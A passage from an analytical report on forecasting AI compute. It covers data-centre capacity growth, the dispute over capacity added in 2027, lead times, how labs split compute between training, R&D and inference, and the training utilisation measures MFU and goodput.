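Both records have grown faster than the longer trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 systems, found that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. According to Epoch AI's summary, their power and hardware cost doubled every year. The study's dataset covered only 10–20% of world capacity, but the recent records cover only a handful of sites and less than two years. The longer trend deserves at least as much weight as the recent records in a forecast that goes beyond the sites already visible.

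The visible sites suggest a pause in the growth of the largest data centre's capacity. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no data centre to have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. A site in Cedar Rapids, for which it lists no user, would reach 3.5 million H100e in November 2027, and Meta's Hyperion would reach 3.7 million in January 2028. That is below the fitted line, which reaches about 5.2 million by January 2028, although Epoch AI describes this growth as a return to trend. From Colossus 2 to Hyperion, the largest data centre's capacity would grow only 2.2× a year.

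Colossus 2 could end the pause early. If Elon Musk's plan for up to 3.1 million H100e there by the end of 2026 fully succeeded, the record would be about twice the trend. Existing sites can expand within months when buildings and power are ready, as the jump from Epoch AI's June forecast to Musk's plan illustrates, so a list of sites can underestimate capacity as well as overestimate it.

Adding up all the sites in Epoch AI's database is a poor way to measure growth in world capacity. When the database launched in late 2025, Epoch AI reported that it included 13 large US sites and covered about 15% of world capacity. Coverage rose to 26% in March 2026 and 44% in September, so much of the difference between successive editions comes from sites that Epoch AI has newly found or added.

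### The dispute over 2027

Forecasts of how much data-centre capacity the world will add in 2027 differ by a factor of two. SemiAnalysis raised its forecast from 43 GW to about 50 GW in October 2026. Brad Gerstner, of the investment firm Altimeter, had called the 43 GW forecast too aggressive and expected about 25 GW, which SemiAnalysis says he described as a "hunch".

SemiAnalysis bases its forecast on tracking individual buildings. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count more than 24 GW at 40 campuses in advanced construction and due in 2027. Most of these campuses are more than half finished, with the outdoor cooling and electrical equipment already in place. SemiAnalysis also reports a total of 60 GW under construction, record construction starts by the big US cloud companies, and just under $1 trillion of binding data-centre leases signed so far in 2026.

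If the count is right, those 40 campuses alone would nearly reach Gerstner's 25 GW, before counting the hundreds of other sites SemiAnalysis tracks. He could still be right if delays were widespread. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues acknowledge that worker shortages and late equipment are common, and they mention a delay at Oracle's site in New Mexico. But a general delay would also push some sites from 2026 into 2027, offsetting part of the loss. If additions double each year, a six-month delay everywhere would reduce 50 GW to about 35 GW, and it would take a full year's delay to reduce it to 25 GW.

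There are also reasons to doubt the higher figure. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind it, so outsiders can't easily check the count. Fifty gigawatts is about as much as the world had built by the end of 2024. Finished cooling equipment is good evidence that a building will open, but it doesn't guarantee there will be chips to fill the building.

Chip sales offer an independent check. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year and installation takes three months, about 66 million H100e would go into use in 2027. They would need 55 GW of IT power at the GB200's 830 watts per H100e, or about 38 GW with chips that use 30% less power per H100e.

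| Power added in 2027 | H100e at 830 W each | H100e with 30% less power each |
|---|---|---|
| 25 GW | 30 million | 43 million |
| 43 GW | 52 million | 74 million |
| 50 GW | 60 million | 86 million |

At 25 GW, data centres could not power 66 million H100e with either kind of chip, so many chips would sit in storage or go unsold. At 43 or 50 GW, chips could run short first, particularly if they are efficient. SemiAnalysis's claim that the shortage may move from data centres to chips is therefore consistent with its own construction forecast. This comparison assumes that the announced gigawatts are IT power used only for AI chips. If they are facility power or include ordinary data centres, they would support fewer AI chips.

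On the same assumptions, the world would have about 42 million H100e operating at the end of 2026. At 830 watts per H100e, adding 25 GW would let that capacity grow 1.7× in 2027, and adding 50 GW would let it grow 2.4×. With more efficient chips, adding 25 GW would allow growth of about 2.0×.

### Whether longer lead times will slow growth

In a 2025 article on lead times, Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow as projects became larger, because each expansion takes longer than the last. Investors would rather fund a tenfold expansion than a thousandfold one, and wait to see whether the resulting products earn a return before deciding on the next.

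Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time, though the same article also gives a figure of eight months and says four months is plausible. The one-year figure matches its estimates for chip purchases and very large data centres. A typical chip purchase costs about $170 million and takes half a year, while a typical very large data centre costs 100 times as much and takes two years longer.

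The article applied this to OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion worth of compute. At 2.2× growth a year, OpenAI would have reached a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Adding a single year for each tenfold increase would delay that by less than two years, but Epoch AI let the delays accumulate from one expansion to the next and arrived at about 2035, which implies average growth of only about 1.5× a year.

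So far investors have financed overlapping projects without waiting for returns, contrary to the argument's assumption. OpenAI plans to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as it did in 2025. When projects overlap, a long lead time does not by itself slow growth. If builders start four times as much capacity each year as the year before, and every project takes two years, the capacity that opens each year also quadruples.

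Growth does slow if the lead time keeps getting longer, because each larger project opens later relative to its start. Suppose the capacity that builders start grows by r orders of magnitude a year, and each order of magnitude adds k years to the lead time. The capacity that opens then grows by:

r ÷ (1 + k × r) orders of magnitude a year

For construction starts that grow 4× a year, r is 0.60, and the results are:

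| Added lead time per tenfold increase | Growth in capacity opened |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0× a year |
| 4 months | 3.2× a year |
| 8 months | 2.7× a year |
| 12 months | 2.4× a year |

The slowdown could therefore be substantial even if investors never pause, but only if lead times lengthen this much. SpaceXAI's two Memphis sites fit Epoch AI's estimate well. Colossus 1 took 122 days to open with 100,000 H100s. Colossus 2, which is about eleven times as large, took a year longer, reaching 1.1 million H100e about 16 months after early 2025. But its first 280,000 H100e were running in less than eight months, so a lab that can use a site before it is finished waits much less than the full lead time.

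Hyperion is evidence against steadily growing delays. In the 2025 article, Epoch AI cited an expected opening in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began. By mid-2026, Epoch AI expected the site to open in January 2028. It also noted that builders can shorten lead times by applying for permits before they have all the money. Two companies' sites are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that money and urgency can shorten a project by a year or more.

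For the next two years, data centres under construction are better evidence of future capacity than a general rule about lead times. Their expected completion dates already include the long lead times, so lowering the forecast to allow for them would count the delay twice. A fall in construction starts would be the first sign of the slowdown that Epoch AI predicted, and it would mostly affect capacity after 2028.

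### How long labs can outgrow the industry

In Epoch AI's example of how labs run out of headroom, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total, at 4× a year compared with 3×. The time their share takes to double is:

ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years

Epoch AI rounds this to 2.5 years. On these numbers, headroom would not be a hard limit within two years. But share of the total stock is a generous measure, because to grow this fast the labs have to win a much larger share of the new chips:

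share of new capacity = share of the stock × (labs' growth − 1) ÷ (world's growth − 1)

In the example, OpenAI and Anthropic would need 30% of the capacity added in the first year and 40% in the second. They would have to outbid cloud companies that also want those chips for their own products.

The example also assumes that world capacity grows faster than recent chip sales support. If sales grow 2.5× a year and chips start operating one quarter after sale, operating capacity would grow about 2.6× a year, from 16 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 42 million at the end of 2026 and 108 million at the end of 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.9 million at the end of 2025. If their capacity grew 4× a year, they would have 11.7 million a year later and 47 million at the end of 2027. To reach those totals, they would need a third of the capacity added worldwide in 2026 and more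 than half of that added in 2027.

For both labs to grow 4× in 2027, they would need 35 million additional H100e. If Gerstner is right about that year, 25 GW would power only 30 million new H100e at 830 watts each. With more efficient chips, it would power 43 million, but the two labs would need over 80% of them. At least one of the labs would almost certainly have to grow more slowly than 4×.

The five frontier labs together have even less room to grow. They had about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 38% of operating capacity with a one-quarter lag. If they all grew 4× a year, they would have 91% of it by the end of 2027. About 10% of AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to China, according to Epoch AI, so this would leave almost nothing for anyone else outside China. One lab could still quadruple its capacity each year by outbidding the others. All five could do so through 2027 only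 if chip production grew much faster than the current trend and enough data centres were finished to house the chips.

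## How much capacity goes to training

A lab divides its chips among several competing uses. Some train the models it will release. Others run experiments, which include trial versions of a planned model, or use existing models to generate synthetic training data. The lab's own staff use models for coding and other work, and customers use them through the lab's products. People draw the line around "training" in at least three places:

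| Use of the chips | Final training runs | All training runs | R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training released models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training full-size models that are never released | No | Yes | Yes |
| Experiments | No | No | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | No | No | Yes |
| Staff use of models | No | No | Depends on the accounts |
| Serving customers | No | No | No |

Denain and Wu measure final training runs, AI 2027 projects the share of compute for all training runs, and company accounts usually report research and development (R&D) compute. The boundaries between categories are also unclear. Attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning count as part of the final run, but similar attempts generated beforehand count as synthetic data, so a lab can change its training share just by changing when it generates them.

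### Measured splits

The most detailed evidence is for OpenAI in 2024. Documents that OpenAI showed to investors that September put the year's spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1.8 billion for inference. They also listed $1 billion for research compute, spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years, which would make OpenAI's actual spending on research compute in 2024 $2 billion. Training and research together would then come to $5 billion, or 74% of total compute spending. The figures include projections for the last quarter and leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

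In an October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the final runs behind the models OpenAI released or announced over about a year, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the video generator Sora Turbo, cost about $480 million. That was 9.6% of spending on R&D compute and 7% of all compute spending. The 9.6% depends on an assumption about OpenAI's accounting. If OpenAI had spread its research costs over three years, R&D compute would have been $6 billion and the share 8%.

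GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the $480 million. The middle values of Epoch AI's ranges for its training run are about 63,000 H100s for 122 days at $2.12 per GPU-hour, which comes to $390 million. In a year without a run of that size, the share would have been much lower.

In March 2026, Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong. Final training runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but that is too low because Denain and Wu could not remove the spending on research for those models from the total.

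All three companies fit the broader finding that final runs take a minority of R&D compute. Companies behind the frontier might use a larger share of theirs for final runs, since they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax fits this idea but Z.ai doesn't, so the evidence is too weak to justify adjusting a forecast for it.

More companies disclose how they divide compute between R&D and inference:

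| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The last three rows come from a breakdown that Epoch AI published in February 2026. Anthropic's figures are second-hand. The $4.1 billion is what the press reported it spent on training, which Epoch AI takes to mean all R&D compute. The $2.7 billion is based on a reported gross margin of 40% and the assumption that the whole cost of serving customers was compute. Denain and Wu put MiniMax's spending at $141 million, almost the same amount as in the table, but over a period three months longer. Unless MiniMax spent next to nothing on R&D compute in late 2024, one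 of the two figures is wrong or they cover different costs, and the 22.6% may be too high.

The roughly even split that Epoch AI reports for OpenAI in 2025 fits the spending figures. The projected $9 billion of R&D compute was 56% of the $16 billion cloud bill, which leaves $7 billion for inference. R&D spending would then have grown 1.8× in a year while inference spending almost quadrupled.

### Spending shares and chip shares

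These percentages are shares of annual spending, so they understate the training allocation in the accounting identity. For example, GPT-4.5's training run cost only about 6% of OpenAI's compute spending for 2024 but used a much larger share of its chips while it ran. Epoch AI thinks the run probably lasted from May to September 2024. If OpenAI's capacity grew steadily that year, it had about 200,000 H100e in the middle of the run, so the estimated 63,000 H100s used for the run were about 32% of its chips. The full range of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s gives 20% to 50%. The share of spending is lower mostly because the run lasted only a third of a year, and partly because OpenAI's bill for 2024 implies more chips than its disclosed power does.

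A final run's share of R&D spending also differs from its share of R&D FLOP. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If a final run took 10% of R&D spending and used its chips twice as efficiently as everything else, it would perform 18% of the R&D FLOP. The identity has a separate term for utilisation, so a forecaster who used 18% as the final run's share would count the higher efficiency twice.

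### Growth from reallocation

Capacity grows only as fast as suppliers can deliver chips, buildings and power, but a lab can reassign chips it already has within days or weeks. If a lab doubles the share of its chips on its largest run, the run's compute doubles with no new hardware. Capacity growing 3× a year takes almost eight months to double.

Suppose a lab has 1.5 million H100e and uses 10% of them for its largest run. Over the next year its capacity triples and it raises the share to 20%. The run then grows 6×, with a factor of 3 from new capacity and a factor of 2 from reallocation. The table continues the example with the same run length and utilisation:

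| Year | Capacity (H100e) | Share on largest run | Run (H100e) | Growth of run | Growth of all other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 million | 10% | 150,000 | | |
| 1 | 4.5 million | 20% | 900,000 | 6× | 2.7× |
| 2 | 13.5 million | 40% | 5.4 million | 6× | 2.3× |
| 3 | 40.5 million | 80% | 32.4 million | 6× | 1.0× |

The first doubling of training's share slows the growth of other uses only slightly, from 3× to 2.7×. By the third year, other uses get no new chips, and a fourth doubling is impossible. Once the share stops rising, the training run grows only as fast as capacity, so extrapolating the 6× growth for one more year would overestimate its compute by a factor of two.

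The layout of a lab's hardware can keep the share of its capacity used in a single training run well below 100%. AI 2027 assumed that OpenAI had one well-connected cluster of about 100,000 H100s in 2024 and could not easily link its other sites for a larger run. Under those assumptions, a lab with 200,000 H100-equivalents in total could not have put more than about half its capacity into one run.

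The share of capacity that goes to training can also fall while capacity grows. If GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI thinks, the share of OpenAI's R&D compute used for its flagship model's final training run fell by more than 40%. Forecasters could not have predicted this from an estimate of capacity.

### Competition from customers

Customers compete with training for the same chips, and in 2026 they were short of them. Record capital spending still wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Developers complained of rate limits and blocked third-party tools, as reported in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*

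Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the supply of inference with demand. It calculates how many tokens a second the world could generate if every GB200 and GB300 sold by the end of 2025 ran Kimi K2.6, a large open model. Those chips make up about 40% of all AI computing power. Epoch AI modelled the time needed for arithmetic and for moving data through memory, then adjusted the results to match 111 real tests of a nearly identical model. The chips could generate 20 billion output tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens, which are common in long coding sessions.

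Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow about 3.4× a year. Two indicators of demand, the number of tokens Google processes and an estimate of the total across all providers, have grown about 10× a year. If these rates continued, demand would almost triple relative to supply each year.

The case for a general shortage is weaker than those growth rates suggest. All providers combined were processing about 5 billion tokens a second, including input. With eight input tokens for every output token, that is less than 600 million output tokens a second, and the chips could generate about 35 times as many for short requests. Demand would take more than three years to catch up with capacity. A shortage looks much closer for long coding tasks. If every developer who uses AI daily used as much as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, compared with the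 500 million available at the longest request length. Most developers use far less than that so far. Token counts are also a poor guide to how many chips are in use unless the size of the models is known, and much of the 10× growth may come from small models that need little compute.

Newer chips relieve some of the pressure. In Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6× in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6×, so each H100e served about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. With that gain, a lab would need only 5.7 times as many H100e if demand grew 10×. Epoch AI's May analysis, by contrast, had inference capacity growing only about as fast as computing power.

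The effect on R&D can be large even so. Take a lab that starts with OpenAI's even split and quadruples its capacity in a year. Its growth in R&D capacity is then:

R&D growth = 8 − inference growth

If a lab's total capacity grows 4× and inference capacity grows at the same rate, R&D capacity also grows 4×. If inference capacity grows 5.7×, R&D capacity grows only 2.3×, and R&D's share of the lab's chips falls from 50% to 29%. If inference capacity grows 8×, serving customers would use all of the lab's chips.

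Instead of meeting all the demand, a lab can raise prices, offer smaller models or ration use. Anthropic, for example, has cut quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times. Serving customers also brings in revenue that can pay for more capacity. If a lab's training share falls from 40% to 30% but the revenue lets it grow its capacity 5× in a year instead of 3.5×, it ends up with slightly more compute for training than if it had kept the higher share. Customer demand will therefore probably lower the training share, but it doesn't by itself give much reason to expect a smaller training run.

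Labs' own staff are becoming another source of demand for computing capacity. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. If staff use took 1% of a lab's chips and kept doubling monthly while capacity quadrupled each year, it would take 10% after four months. Growth that fast can't last long, and the dollar value of staff use may rise faster than the share of chips it takes. But staff use could take a noticeable share of capacity within the forecast period, and the labs' published accounts may not show it separately.

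### What forecasters assume

Forecasters' assumptions about the training share differ widely. AI 2027's compute forecast has a leading lab using 40% of its compute for training runs from 2024 to 2026 and 20% by the end of 2027. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, adopt the 40% for 2025 and 2026 but use 30% for 2027 and 2028. They also note that the training share in *GATE* starts at 90% in 2024 and falls to 70% in 2028.

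| Source | What counts as training | Starting share | Final share | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | All training runs | 40% (2024) | 20% (late 2027) | 0.50× |
| Kumar and Manning | Training of released models | 40% (2025) | 30% (2028) | 0.75× |
| *GATE*, as cited by Kumar and Manning | Possibly everything except inference | 90% (2024) | 70% (2028) | 0.78× |

The estimates are much closer when they cover the same categories. Besides the 40% for training, AI 2027 assigns 20% of compute in 2024 to synthetic data, 4% to experiments and 1% to automated research. That makes 65% for R&D, fairly close to the 74% that Epoch AI's figures imply for OpenAI that year. If *GATE*'s training share also covers all R&D, its 90% should be compared with AI 2027's 65% rather than the 40%, and is only somewhat high.

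Whether training's share of compute rises or falls can depend on how training is defined. In AI 2027, the share for training runs halves by the end of 2027, but the R&D total rises from 65% to 83% because experiments grow to 35% of the lab's compute. OpenAI's R&D share has so far fallen instead. It was roughly half in 2025, when AI 2027 assumed 68%, and was already below the 70% that *GATE* expects in 2028.

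Differences in definition explain only part of the gap between AI 2027's 40% for training runs and the 7% that Epoch AI's figures give for OpenAI's final runs. Unreleased models account for some of it, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much. AI 2027 calls its allocation a best guess, and its examples add up to only 22% of the year's chip time for a lab with an average of 250,000 H100e. They are 100,000 H100s used for four months of pre-training and the same number used for two and a half months of reinforcement learning. Kumar and Manning apply the 40% to released models only, for which the measured share is much lower.

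An error in the estimated share of capacity that goes to training matters less when a forecast starts from a known run. If run length and utilisation stay the same, the run's compute grows in proportion to capacity times the share, so the share's starting level cancels out. Kumar and Manning's assumptions and *GATE*'s would then slow growth by almost the same amount in total, despite their very different starting levels. A forecast that starts from a lab's capacity needs the level, measured in chips as for GPT-4.5.

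## How much of peak performance a training run gets

The chips that a lab assigns to a training run do far less useful arithmetic than their specifications promise. They wait for data from memory and from each other, and when one of them breaks, the whole run may stop. The utilisation term in the accounting identity covers these losses. In full, its two factors are:

MFU = useful FLOP per training step ÷ (seconds per step × number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

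goodput = time spent on steps that the final model keeps ÷ total duration of the run

A run with 40% MFU and 90% goodput gets 0.40 × 0.90 = 36% of peak. Useful FLOP are the operations the model itself requires, usually 6 × active parameters × tokens. They exclude calculations that a chip repeats to save memory.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail to check the product of MFU and goodput against a second estimate. Reflection pre-trained Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens, using 6,144 Nvidia GB300s for 21.9 days. MFU was 21% at full speed but averaged 18%, because the run took a while to speed up again after each restart. Multiplying that average by the goodput of 77% gives a utilisation of 14%. The parameter rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 13% of what the chips could have done at peak in that time.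 A forecaster who assumed the usual 35% would have overestimated the run's compute by a factor of 2.7.

### Why chips run below their peak

An H100 falls short of its rated speed even when it only multiplies large matrices. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering, cites a practical maximum of 794.5 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, 80% of the official 989 trillion. The study's training runs reached 56% model FLOP utilization (MFU), but on only 128 chips.

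Larger runs lose more to communication. A frontier model doesn't fit on one chip, so labs split each layer across several chips, place different layers on different chips, and train many copies of the whole arrangement on different data. Each split forces chips to exchange results. When the layers form a pipeline, the later groups of chips also sit idle until the first results reach them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its largest model of that year, gives the idle time as a fraction of productive time:

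idle fraction = (P − 1) ÷ (V × M)

P is the number of chip groups in the pipeline, V is the number of slices of the model that each group holds, and M is the number of pieces into which the data for each copy of the model is cut. Meta used 16 groups (P = 16). When it went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips, it kept the total batch size the same, so the number of sequences per copy fell from 32 to 16. If each group held eight slices (V = 8) and each sequence was one piece (so M fell from 32 to 16), the idle fraction rose from 6% to 12%. That would lower MFU from 43% to 41%, matching the drop Meta measured.

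Memory limits lower MFU more. Chips keep intermediate results until they calculate the adjustments to the parameters, and if there isn't enough memory, they discard the results and recompute them later. Recomputing everything adds about 2 FLOP to every useful 6, so a quarter of the arithmetic doesn't count towards MFU. Long texts make the problem worse. Llama 3's MFU fell to 38% when Meta trained it on sequences of 131,072 tokens, and Beam's fell from 13.7% with 32,000-token sequences to 7.7% with 512,000. Part of Beam's decline may come from how Reflection counts FLOP, because its count leaves out the work of relating tokens to each other, which grows with the length of the text.

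Approaching peak performance is even harder for mixture-of-experts models. Their experts sit on different chips, so each mixture-of-experts layer has to send every token to its experts and collect the results, and it does relatively little arithmetic for the data it moves.

Chips training a model together can also run only as fast as the slowest one. Meta found that a single slow chip could hold back thousands, and that midday heat changed Llama 3's training speed by 1–2%. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 combines about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. If every chip ran at the speed of an H100, the site would lose only about 12% of its peak, because the faster GB200s are a small part of it. Tom's Hardware reports a securities firm's view that this mixture made the site inefficient for training, but network or software problems would have to explain any larger loss.

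### Measured values

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes two runs on 9,600 H100-generation chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) covers Meta's larger jobs. An earlier ByteDance result, for its MegaScale system, comes second-hand from *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

| Run | Reported | Chips | Useful FLOP/s per chip | MFU (16-bit peak) | Goodput |
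|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, MegaScale | 2024 | 12,288 A100s | 172 trillion | 55% | |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 2024 | 16,384 H100s | 400 trillion | 41% | over 90% |
| ByteDance, dense model | 2025 | 9,600 | | | up to 97% |
| Meta, recurring job | 2026 | about 32,000 | | | 95–97% |
| Meta, short test | 2026 | 98,000 H100s | 450 trillion | 46% | 80% (calculated) |
| Reflection AI, Beam | 2026 | 6,144 GB300s | 405 trillion | 18% | 77% |

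The GB300's peak is 2.3 times the H100's, yet Beam's training run got about the same useful speed from each chip as Llama 3's did. The comparison is unfair to the newer chip, because Beam is sparse and a startup's first model, while Llama 3 is dense. It still shows how H100e counts can exaggerate growth, because MFU falls when a lab switches to faster chips and the rest of the system doesn't keep up.

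ByteDance published its model FLOPs utilization (MFU) only in relative terms. MFU rose by a factor of 1.25 during the three-month run of a dense model and 1.58 during the one-month run of a mixture-of-experts model, as engineers replaced early code with faster versions. A figure from the last week of a run can therefore be well above the average over the whole run, which is the figure needed to estimate compute.

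The lowest figure is xAI's. An internal memo put the company's MFU at about 11% when it had some 500,000 chips, according to The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*. A researcher at a rival told the publication that most of xAI's competitors find it hard to exceed 40%. It isn't clear whether the 11% describes one training run or the whole fleet. A fleet average would include chips that were idle between experiments, so it would be a poor guide to the efficiency of a large run.

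### Failures and restarts

Goodput depends on how often a run stops and how much each stop costs:

goodput ≈ 1 − time lost per interruption ÷ average time between interruptions

If chips fail independently at a fixed rate, the average time between interruptions is one chip's average time between failures divided by the number of chips. *FFTrainer* (2025) puts the typical figure for one chip at 80,000 to 100,000 hours, or about ten years. At 90,000 hours, a run on 10,000 chips fails every nine hours on average, and a run on 100,000 chips every 54 minutes. If each failure wastes ten minutes, goodput (the share of time spent on useful training) is 98% with 10,000 chips and 81% with 100,000. With 500,000 chips, failures would come every 11 minutes, so the same ten-minute loss would leave the run hardly progressing.

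Real jobs stop more often, because servers, networks and software fail too:

| Job | Chips | Time between interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, smaller jobs | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 8,100 |
| Beam, pre-training | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 29,000 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 2.8 hours | 46,000 |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 |
| Meta, estimate for the largest scale | 98,000 | 18 minutes | 29,000 |

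The first row is from *TrainMover* (2024). The last column varies tenfold, but it would be constant if all chips failed at the same rate. Operators clearly differ in how well they find and remove bad hardware, so a forecaster shouldn't apply one cluster's failure rate to another.

The last two rows matter most for frontier runs, but they imply different failure rates per chip. At the 32,000-chip job's rate, a run on 98,000 chips would stop about every 50 minutes, not every 18. Salpekar and colleagues measured a restart time of about ten minutes for a run of this size. Restarts that long would leave 44% of the time productive with a stop every 18 minutes (8 minutes in 18), and 80% with a stop every 50. The 44% therefore depends heavily on a per-chip failure rate nearly three times that of Meta's smaller job. Neither percentage accounts for the steps that the run has to repeat.

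Meta's remedy is to train 12 copies of the model, each on 8,192 chips, and let the other 11 continue when one fails. In a short test, losing a copy and taking it back stopped the whole run for about three minutes in total. At one failure every 18 minutes, goodput would be:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%

The 8 is the undisturbed time, and the 7 is the time when 11 of the 12 copies are working. Meta ran the test only once, and it expects two fixes to halve the stall.

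Training runs also lose time to repeated work. A run regularly saves its state in a checkpoint and goes back to the latest one after a failure. Saving usually pauses training, so labs may do it only every 30 minutes, in which case a failure loses 15 minutes of work on average. Wan and colleagues found a way to save after every step that lowers MFU by less than 1%. In the same tests on 16,384 chips, saving after every step with a standard method lowered MFU by more than half. They also reduced the time to restart after a code change from 768 seconds to 65. Deliberate edits to code or data caused 17% of the incidents that ByteDance recorded over three months.

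Beam's goodput rose from 73% to 92% in the last fifth of the run, after Reflection had installed its fixes. Goodput over the whole run was 77%, or about 83% excluding the 1.7 days when the cluster did other work. Meta's OPT-175B lost 56% of its time to failures on only 992 chips, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). Better engineering has so far more than offset the added failures in larger clusters, at least up to about 32,000 chips.

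Newer chips also help, because failures depend on the number of chips rather than on H100e. The example run's 500,000 H100e would take about 200,000 GB200s. Capacity estimates also include spare chips, which are a smaller loss. Reflection assigned 64 of the 72 chips in each rack to the run and kept the other eight for lower-priority work and repairs.

### Lower-precision arithmetic

When a lab switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, its MFU falls. The peak speed in the denominator doubles, but useful speed rises by less because only the matrix multiplications get faster.

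Suppose a run has 40% MFU in 16-bit arithmetic and spends 60% of each step on matrix multiplications. If 8-bit arithmetic halves the time for that part, each step takes 70% as long, and the lab gets 43% more compute from the same chips. The published MFU nevertheless falls to 29% if it is measured against the higher 8-bit peak, so the run appears to have become less efficient.

Some reports are hard to interpret because the percentage of peak depends on the number format. Salpekar and colleagues report 450 trillion FLOP/s per chip in Meta's 98,000-chip test but don't clearly state the format. That speed is 46% of the 16-bit peak or 23% of the 8-bit peak. Ceramic AI's *The yield rate of large training clusters* quotes 390 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which is 39% of the 16-bit peak or 20% of the 8-bit peak. Useful FLOP/s per chip is safer to record because it doesn't depend on the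 choice of peak.

Each switch to a lower-precision format gives a one-time gain, and labs can't always make the switch. Reflection trained Beam mostly in 16-bit arithmetic, with 32-bit for the most sensitive parts, and used the 8-bit and 4-bit formats only to run the finished model.

### Reinforcement learning

In pre-training, a chip processes thousands of tokens at once and reuses each parameter many times after fetching it from memory. In reinforcement learning, the model first writes its attempts one token at a time, so the chips spend much of their time moving parameters and do little arithmetic. Attempts also vary in length, and some pause while an outside program runs, such as one that tests the model's code.

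Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for four weeks of reinforcement learning. For every chip that updated the model, 3.9 to 5.4 others generated attempts, so about four fifths of the chips were doing inference. If Beam trained once on every token it generated, the inference chips did only a quarter of the arithmetic, because generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6.

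The report gives no MFU for this stage, but these proportions allow an estimate. If the updating chips reached 13.7%, as in Beam's training on 32,000-token sequences, the average over all the chips was:

13.7% × (8 ÷ 6) ÷ (1 + 3.9) = 3.7%

With 5.4 generating chips for each updating chip, the figure was 2.9% of peak performance. Both results fall within the 1% to 10% range in Denain and Wu's appendix and below the 5% to 20% range in their main text. This supports the lower range, but one open lab's run isn't enough to establish which range applies to the frontier labs.

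On this estimate, reinforcement learning took 2.2 times as many chip-hours as Beam's pre-training but performed only half to two thirds as many FLOP. Applying the pre-training utilisation of 14% to the reinforcement learning chip-hours would overstate their FLOP by a factor of about four or five.

As labs expand reinforcement learning, their average utilisation will fall even if neither stage of training becomes less efficient, because reinforcement learning has lower utilisation than pre-training. For example, a lab might get 35% MFU in pre-training and 5% in reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning grows from a tenth of the run's chip-time to half, the average falls from 32% to 20%, and the same chips perform 38% fewer FLOP in the same time. The model may well be better as a result, but that gain should be counted under software efficiency.

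### Training across several sites

Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in a company discussion of GPT-4.5 that OpenAI trained the model across several clusters because no single cluster had enough compute. He also said that another tenfold increase would require better ways to tolerate faults. OpenAI hasn't published the run's model FLOP utilization (MFU).

Meta's 98,000-chip test used four neighbouring buildings. Messages between buildings took 30 times as long as messages within a rack, but Meta kept each copy of the model inside one building. Only gradients, the copies' proposed adjustments to the parameters, had to travel between buildings, once per step of about 20 seconds. That is probably why the run still reached 450 trillion FLOP/s per chip.

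Exchanging gradients is manageable between neighbouring sites but demanding over long distances. With 3 trillion parameters and 4 bytes per gradient, each copy of the model has to send about 12 terabytes per step, or roughly 5 terabits per second in each direction if spread over 20 seconds. A lab with slower links could exchange gradients less often, but that is a different training method and might reduce the model's quality.

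Reinforcement learning is easier to split across sites than pre-training. The chips that generate attempts need new parameters only occasionally and send back finished attempts, so a lab could put them at sites too small or too distant for pre-training. A final run could then use a larger share of the lab's capacity, but its average MFU would be lower.

### Utilisation as a source of growth

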